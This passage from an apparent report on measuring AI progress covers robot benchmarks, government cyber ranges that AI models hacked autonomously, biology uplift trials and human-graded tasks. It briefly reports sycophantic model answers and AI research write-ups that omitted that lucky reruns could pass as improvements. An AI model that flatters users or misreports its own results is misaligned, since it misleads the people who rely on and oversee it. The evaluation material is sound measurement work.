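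Most of these systems build on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a task and produces motor commands. The action model in A²-MEAS plans 50 commands at a time, each with 23 numbers for the wheels, torso, arms and grippers. The robot carries out at most 32 of them before the model plans again from new images. A separate language model monitors for failures and suggests corrections. Adding this model raised the rate of full success from 40.6% to 45.4%, so the action model accounts for most of the result.

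Larchenko and colleagues give the clearest measure of a year's progress from training alone. They improved their winning 2025 model, mainly by training it for longer, and its Q-score on the same 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371. They had less success with some of the new tasks, and gave 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot through software tools for looking and moving after practising on other versions of each task. Astra's average Q-score on those 14 tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained model. The researchers had picked the tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the sixfold difference is weak evidence about the other 86.

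Other experiments found that a language model can make up for some weaknesses of trained robot models. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a system with a language model in charge succeeded in 37 of 100 attempts at five BEHAVIOR tasks, while π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, succeeded in seven. *RoboHarness* (2026) had mixed results with a small Qwen model. It beat the 2025 winner at picking up rubbish, with a Q-score of 0.87 against 0.67, but scored only 0.40 at turning on a radio, which the 2025 runner-up did perfectly. A person had written instructions for each task, so the model did not work out the whole plan itself.

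### Why robots improve more slowly

Language models learn from billions of pages that people wrote for other purposes. Stanford HAI notes that robots have no comparable supply of recorded actions, so someone has to produce the data with a physical robot or a detailed simulator. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, people spent 1,950 hours steering the simulated robot through 20,000 demonstrations for the 2026 contest. That averages about 20 hours per chore.

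More money can ease this shortage. The Chinese company AgiBot has had people operate about 100 humanoid robots for up to 17 hours a day, which could yield up to 1,700 hours of data daily. Generated video is another source of data. The runner-up in the 2026 contest used Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a model that can generate both video and robot actions, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026). Training time was also a limit in the contest. Larchenko and colleagues had time for only about one pass through the demonstrations, and their 2025 model was still improving when the deadline came.

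Successful demonstrations also don't teach a robot how to recover from a mistake, as Robot Learning Collective noted after the 2025 contest. The Shanghai researchers studied this problem with a physical robot that makes filter coffee. If one edge of the filter's support ring slips below the rim of the cup, pushing down harder will wedge it. The robot has to lift the ring, line it up and try again. At two filter-handling steps, simply retrying succeeded after 14% and 8% of failures. Adding a small network that took the failed attempt into account raised these rates to 94% and 82%.

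Testing is also slow. One full BEHAVIOR evaluation in the Shanghai study had 1,000 attempts, which would have taken an estimated 1,275 hours (53 days) if the simulator had run them one after another. The researchers finished in 18 hours by running many at once on eight graphics processors. They could not speed up a physical robot this way. A coffee run takes about four minutes, so 100 runs take nearly seven hours, plus the time someone needs to put everything back in place between runs. Researchers therefore run few trials. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

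Physical objects also vary in ways that are hard to predict or simulate. A cup may be slippery, and a robot that grasps it at a slight angle may be unable to set it down properly a minute later. The Shanghai team's action model succeeded 94% of the time on a simulated benchmark of short two-armed tasks, and in 58% of trials on 12 tabletop tasks with a physical robot. Because the tasks differed, the gap doesn't measure the effect of moving from simulation to reality. On the same physical tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 27% of trials.

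Robots do better in places that change little from day to day, such as assembly lines, than in most homes, which are far less predictable. According to Stanford HAI, a humanoid robot from Figure AI spent 11 months at a BMW factory and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

The best models no longer lag on commonsense puzzles, though many smaller ones still fail at unfamiliar games. Spatial reasoning still lagged far behind in the first half of 2026, especially for routes and relative distances. Robots remain furthest behind, even though their scores in simulated homes are rising quickly. Language models now help robots decide what to do, and the Shanghai researchers report that GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 public robot models on RoboDojo, a 42-task test. Its remaining weaknesses on the test were precision and fast movement, which are much closer to Moravec's original examples than puzzles are.

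## Cybersecurity and life-science tests

Governments test AI models in cybersecurity and the life sciences because the same abilities can help defenders or attackers, and can be used for medicine or weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers its results up to October 2025. Models beat people with doctorates on hard biology questions in early 2024, but none completed an expert-level cyber task until 2025. Cyber scores then rose very quickly, but the largest trial of AI help in a real laboratory found little benefit.

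### Cyber tasks in human time

The institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. Two years later, the best models completed half of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 tasks at four levels and reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in spring 2026. GPT-5.4 had passed 52.4%.

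In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applied METR's time-horizon method to these short, self-contained tasks. The institute timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It gave each model at most 2.5 million tokens per task and measured the horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on this measure.

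In November 2025, the institute estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. The earlier estimate drew on results going back to 2023 and relied on experts' guesses about task length. The later one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Much of the change may come from leaving out the slower years rather than from progress speeding up between the two estimates.

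GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. The institute could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

### Why near-perfect scores hide the horizon

Testers need tasks long enough that the model starts to fail to locate its 80% horizon. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed the token limit.

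A perfect record sets a lower limit on the horizon but no useful upper limit. Suppose a model tries six ten-hour tasks once each, and its odds of failure grow with task length as they do in METR's software suite. It would solve all six about 26% of the time if its 80% horizon were ten hours, 82% if it were 100 hours, and 97% if it were 1,000 hours. Six successes therefore make a ten-hour horizon look somewhat unlikely, but are little help in telling a 100-hour horizon from a 1,000-hour one.

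The token limit was partly a way around this problem, because without it success rates were too high for the institute to calculate horizons. Under the limit, strong models sometimes ran out of tokens and failed, which kept their scores comparable with those of older models. But the limit also means that the published horizons understate what models can do, and probably understate recent growth too, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In its network simulations, the institute let models use up to 100 million tokens and expected that more would have improved results further.

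Scores also depend on the harness. In an earlier experiment, two weeks of work on the harness raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved harness also matched the original's 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens.

### Simulated networks

The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must work through from start to finish. The first range a model completed was The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in three.

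A small difference in reliability per step can produce a gap this wide, as it can on long computer-use tasks. Over 32 equally hard steps, a model with 96.3% reliability per step would succeed 30% of the time, and one with 98.4% would succeed 60% of the time.

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls. The designers deliberately left a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run.

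The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large gain for models released about two months apart.

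The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended, and that no security team was monitoring the network or responding. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions. These conditions don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded, although Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The comparison between models is therefore stronger evidence than the absolute result, which is weak evidence of how the models would perform against a defended company.

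Other tests put the same two generations closer together. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on two sets of harder challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
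| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The odds of success rose about tenfold on the Easy challenges but only 2.4-fold on the Medium ones. Sol had scored slightly higher on Hard than on Easy, so either the labels don't match what is hard for a model or the samples are too small to show that they do. Either way, GPT-6 Astra improved a great deal and still had much left to solve. The rise in Zero Energy's success rate from 0% to 100% reflects real progress but exaggerates how large it was.

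### Cyber compared with software and general ability

The institute made a comparable estimate for software using METR's data. At 80% reliability, the software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. The cyber estimate of 4.7 months excludes the two models that beat the trend, and it ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model the institute leaves out. The horizons in the two domains have therefore grown at about the same speed, as far as these data can show.

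Much cybersecurity work consists of reading and writing code, so cybersecurity results are not independent evidence of fast progress outside programming.

Epoch AI also offers a cybersecurity version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch added 34. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on cyber tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The index can thus show that one company's models are unusually good at cyber work, or that a new model has made a sudden jump.

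Epoch's cyber index can't show whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability over several years, because Epoch scales every domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Even if cyber ability had advanced twice as fast, the two long-run trends would look alike. The institute's doubling times are better evidence of rates of progress, although they are based on a small number of long tasks.

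### Questions about biology and chemistry

The institute's biology and chemistry tests each have more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022, models scored about 23% in biology, roughly 40% below the experts in that subject. By 2025, the best model scored about 61%, roughly 60% above them.

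The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about fivefold in roughly three years, doubling every 12 to 15 months. On GPQA Diamond, they doubled every three to six months between July 2023 and August 2025. The institute's record starts earlier, before the fastest gains, and its dates are approximate. Still, the two tests cover overlapping subjects and gave quite different speeds, which is a reason not to treat either as the rate of progress in science as a whole.

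Models also passed experts at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. Biologists scored 44% on the institute's written troubleshooting questions. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model did, with the best scoring above 80%. On questions that included photographs, models first passed experts in mid-2025, about a year later than on the written ones, which is consistent with their general weakness in visual perception.

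The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, also includes practical questions, often with images. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, which is a demanding comparison.

Models compare less favorably with experts on one part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology research. On OpenAI's version of its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, experts score 54%, while GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from early 2026, scored 43.8%. Whether models are better than experts at troubleshooting evidently depends on who wrote the questions and which experts answered them.

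Newer tests use the records of real laboratories. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave agents the evidence that a laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. A one-sentence hint often helped, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not recognized when to apply it.

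These scores call for some caution because the criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice, and because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that proved too easy for a model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a similar benchmark in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks based on raw data. OpenAI argued that older tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers, which are clearer than most of what a laboratory produces.

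### Novices in the laboratory

AI clearly helps people without training to answer questions and write plans. In one of the institute's studies, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a laboratory procedure, compared with those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But they did worse than the models did alone, so some of the models' ability was lost when a novice asked the questions and judged the answers.

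*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet only or the internet and leading AI models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

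The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. The largest effect was on a basic task, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others completed. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, that gap was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

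So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate reduction, to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is improbable for those models and users. A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten participants and OpenAI's o1, also found no statistically clear effect.

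One explanation for the gap between exam scores and laboratory results is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the manual and visual skills people learn through practice. Both groups in the larger trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

Bad advice from the models was also to blame. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the trial's transcripts for the research groups SecureBio and RAND. Their November 2026 report, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including the wrong choice of materials. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. Wrong answers should therefore become less of a barrier as models improve, but a lack of hands-on practice may hold novices back as much as before. The 1.4-fold estimate describes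 mid-2025 models and is probably too low for current ones.

There is less agreement on whether people simply used the models too little. The institute says novices in its laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted with the model more. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between use and success on the one task where they could test it. Even a clear link would not show that more use caused the success, because keener participants might both ask more questions and work more carefully.

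### Seconds and months

A computer can check the results of most cyber tests in seconds, though an attempt may take many hours. In some of the institute's ranges, each stage hides a short piece of text called a flag, which the model can find only by completing that stage. A program then compares the model's answer with the correct flag. Testers can also run many attempts at once. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000. The institute tested the model over four days in November and published the results within three weeks.

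The novice trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time for one comparison, and the results appeared six months after it ended. By then, the developers had released stronger models. An experiment can also fail because of a spoiled sample or a clumsy movement, so a single failure is weak evidence that the advice was bad. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, also contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

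As a shortcut, the institute has language models score written laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, where a score below five means an essential component is missing, and then tests selected instructions in a real laboratory. This lets it compare many models cheaply, but the scores are reliable only as far as they match the experimental results, and the experiments remain slow. Working scientists seem to face the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

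A program can check whether a model has reached its goal in a simulated network, but not whether an alert security team would have stopped the model. The institute plans to add active defences to these simulated networks. Tests with automated defences would still be quick to run, but tests against human defenders would take people's time, as laboratory trials do.

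## Writing, advice and research judgement, where people must grade

No program can reliably check whether a short story is good or a research proposal is worth pursuing. People have to decide what counts as better, and experienced people often disagree.

The simplest way to grade such work is a blind pairwise comparison, in which a grader sees two pieces of work without knowing who made them and picks the better one. Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular task, each worth a number of points. A language model, called a model grader, can apply the rubric or pick the winner in place of a person at far lower cost. Researchers can also measure outcomes instead of opinions, such as whether people who received advice made the right decision.

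### What a preference rating measures

Testers who collect many pairwise comparisons usually turn them into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If model A has rating *R*_A and model B has rating *R*_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the comparisons, or 64%. A 200-point lead raises that to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%.

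Only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predictions, so a rating of 1,500 doesn't mean a model is 50% better than one rated 1,000. If every model in a pool improved equally, the gaps between their ratings would stay the same. Keeping old models in the pool shows whether new ones are better, but not whether any of them is good. A 64% win rate could come from a slight improvement in nearly every answer or a large improvement in a few.

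Unreliable graders also shrink the gaps. Suppose a new model does better work than its predecessor on 90% of tasks, a lead of about 380 points if graders were always right. Graders who recognise the better work 82% of the time would prefer the new model in 76% of comparisons, a lead of about 200 points. Graders who recognise it only 60% of the time would prefer the new model in 58%, a lead of 56 points. The same progress would look much slower in a domain where quality is hard to judge.

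### Biases in people and models

Random grading errors make progress look smaller, but systematic biases can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues told one model to be brief or detailed and compared those answers with the ones it gave by default. With a language model as judge, the win rate of the instructed answers ranged from 23% to 64%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%.

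*DesignTaste* (2026) also lists position bias and self-preference as known concerns with model graders, citing a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. In that study, GPT-4 seemed to favour its own answers and GPT-3.5 did not, but the researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

The order in which works are presented can ruin a test even when people supply the verdicts. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, checked a pilot benchmark with 250 pairs of works and three human experts. The preferred work came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a model could have got that score by always picking the first. Clues in the file names alone were enough to score 91.2%. Shuffling the order removed the position problem, but all five models then got every pair about books, brands and technology right, because those pairs were too easy.

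People also like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people consulted models about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers as higher in quality. A preference rating would have counted the flattering answers as better advice.

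Developers can benefit from such preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a chatty experimental version of Llama 4 in a public chatbot ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version later came 32nd.

### Professional documents

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, avoids one weakness of Elo ratings by using a fixed opponent. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, take a professional about seven hours on average, and produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and records a win, tie or loss.

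The table shows how often a model's work won or tied. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses the December result, and the two 2026 results come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Release | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

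On GDPval, the odds of at least a tie with a professional rose about sixfold from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5, doubling roughly every three months for just under nine months. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, they rose ninefold, while the odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath rose only about threefold, as accuracy went from 25% in Epoch AI's tests to 51.7% in OpenAI's. The two kinds of odds aren't equivalent, because once a model's work is nearly as good as a professional's, a small improvement across all tasks can change many verdicts. Still, the GDPval results are no evidence that a domain must advance slowly because people grade it.

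Disagreement among experts may now be making further progress hard to see. In OpenAI's original study, two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If every verdict were a win or a loss and all experts were equally reliable, each would recognise the better work about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons, so GPT-5.5's score may be close to the maximum. The maximum is probably somewhat higher than 82%, because ties count in the model's favour and experts agree more when one document is clearly better.

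Attractive formatting may also sway graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48% on presentations. The tasks themselves also differed, which could explain some of the gap.

Comparisons with professionals are incomplete for the newest models. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis runs models on GDPval's 220 public tasks, but its Elo ratings compare models with each other rather than with professionals.

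Like the Remote Labor Index, GDPval gives models clear assignments. Epoch AI tried models on less clearly defined work of its own, including graphic design and research planning, where they had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65% on Epoch's rubrics. Epoch later found that no model met its standard for employees. These results are compatible because a document that meets two thirds of the criteria may still be unusable.

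### Fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) provides the clearest comparison with professional writers. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked three chatbots and graduates of leading writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared the passages blind.

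When the chatbots worked from ordinary prompts, experts strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio for choosing the AI writing was 0.13 on quality and 0.16 on faithfulness to the author's style, where 1 means no preference. Ordinary readers had no consistent preference, so how far behind AI seemed depended largely on who did the grading.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. Experts now preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 on quality and 8.16 on style. The chatbots' poor results with ordinary prompts therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit on how well they could write. The change may have come from replacing their usual style with a particular author's. But a short imitation doesn't test whether a model can plan a novel or develop its own style.

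*Art or Artifice?* (2023), an earlier study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, had ten creative writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. The two studies used different tasks and graders, so they don't establish how fast AI writing improved between 2023 and 2025. Models couldn't replace the expert graders in 2023, because none of those tried as judges gave verdicts that correlated positively with the experts'.

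### Health advice

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from May 2025, uses rubrics instead of direct comparisons. TechRound reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build the benchmark's 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth up to ten points, and replies lose points for harmful or misleading advice. If a conversation has 20 points available and a reply earns 15 but loses eight for a dangerous suggestion, it scores 7/20, or 35%.

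GPT-4.1 does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. Using a model as the grader makes repeated testing affordable, but its grades can become less reliable as models change, as happened with newer agents on the Remote Labor Index.

Scores published by OpenAI rose quickly at first. GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o1 41.8%, o3 59.8% and the reasoning version of GPT-5 67.2%. On a harder set of conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and GPT-5 46.2%. Because the test is consistent, these gains are good evidence of progress in written answers, although rubrics with many items can favour long replies.

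A successor, HealthBench Professional, tests conversations between models and clinicians. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three doctors reviewed every example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
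| Doctors | 43.7 |

OpenAI's general models gained only two points on the benchmark between August 2025 and March 2026, while their share of wins or ties on GDPval more than doubled. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in the product for clinicians, so an insensitive test doesn't easily explain the flat scores. The choice of cases may instead have held them down. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark, report that about a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately trying to make models fail.

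The doctors in this comparison were specialists in the relevant field and had unlimited time and web access. Their score is a demanding baseline for written answers, but the comparison doesn't show that patients would do better with the model. A practising doctor can ask further questions, examine the patient and leave out details that would earn points on a checklist.

A randomised trial with ordinary users found a large gap between test scores and useful help. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their normal sources. Users often left out important details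 or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions, but a higher HealthBench score wouldn't prove that they do.

Trained clinicians benefited more. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians whose software included an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly.

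### Planning experiments

Research judgement includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two by outcome, so no grader had to decide whether an experiment sounded promising. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test described experiments and a fixed coding agent carried them out. The model could use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI processor, and it was graded by the score of the system it developed.

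Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

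Progress was much slower when measured by final score. The models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ so much because improvements become harder to find during a run. Suppose an expert achieves 90% of the eventual gain in 17 hours and the last 10% in another 23. A model whose results were 11% better at every point would match the expert's final score after 17 hours, which makes it about 2.3 times as efficient. Efficiency matters most to a laboratory short of computing time, while the final score is a better guide to how good the resulting systems are.

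TasteVal's tasks are unusually easy to check, which might make progress look faster than in ordinary research. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation scores in four tasks. Claude Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model was eight times as efficient as the older one with scores visible and about nine times as efficient with scores hidden. Four tasks and two models provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that hiding the score lowers performance without slowing progress.

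### Finding a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. The full report of the same name (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5's result at 2%. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, so a lucky result could look like an improvement, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or omitted it. Jaffe and Sherburn found a related weakness in Fable 5.1 on TasteVal. It rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest human experts measured how much results varied by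 chance.

The two evaluations are compatible because TasteVal's tasks reward skilful use of known methods, while Epoch's test required a new one. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' submissions had none either. Epoch's test also used older models than Opus 5.5 and only one human paper for comparison, so its percentages are a poor basis for a general estimate.

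*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the distinction with two case studies. Agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

Judging research ideas is also difficult. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the final 92 pairs include only judgements made with strong confidence. Even so, humans agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 scored 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

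### Slow progress or poor measurement

AI can progress quickly even in domains where people must grade the work. It improved at least as fast at professional documents as at mathematics, though the flat scores on HealthBench Professional suggest a real slowdown in one kind of medical work. For fiction and original research ideas, the evidence shows how well particular models did but is too sparse to give a rate of progress, which may be slow.

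A better test would mix old and new models' work in one blind comparison, with the same experts judging all of it. If the experts agreed but rarely preferred the newer work, progress would be slow. If they often disagreed about the same pairs, the test would be too noisy to tell. Measuring outcomes too would reveal any progress that graders miss, and any improvements in style that don't lead to better outcomes.

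METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted an outcome test that researchers could repeat with each generation of models. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The test measures what a person and a model achieve together, so it includes the effect of the model's advice on the person's decisions.

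A test of originality is harder to repeat because the answer does not stay secret. By the time Epoch finished its report, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably learned the human method from their training data. They scored higher than the earlier models, but Epoch could no longer treat their results as evidence of invention. Each new round will need a method that is absent from the latest models' training data.

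## Whether capability profiles are evening out

Finding out whether AI abilities are becoming more even requires comparing domains whose tests differ in difficulty and scoring. Some researchers place many benchmarks on one statistical scale, while others measure each ability against human performance. The statistical scales are mostly used to test whether a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others, which is a slightly different question.

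### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with a logistic formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a slightly better model then solves many more of them. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the slope is shallow and scores rise gradually. The table shows predicted scores for two imaginary benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.

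| Model's ability | Steep benchmark (*α* = 0.4) | Shallow benchmark (*α* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 38% |
| 145 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 88% | 62% |

Epoch AI notes that a steep benchmark is likely to saturate quickly, while a shallow one can distinguish between models over a wider range of ability.

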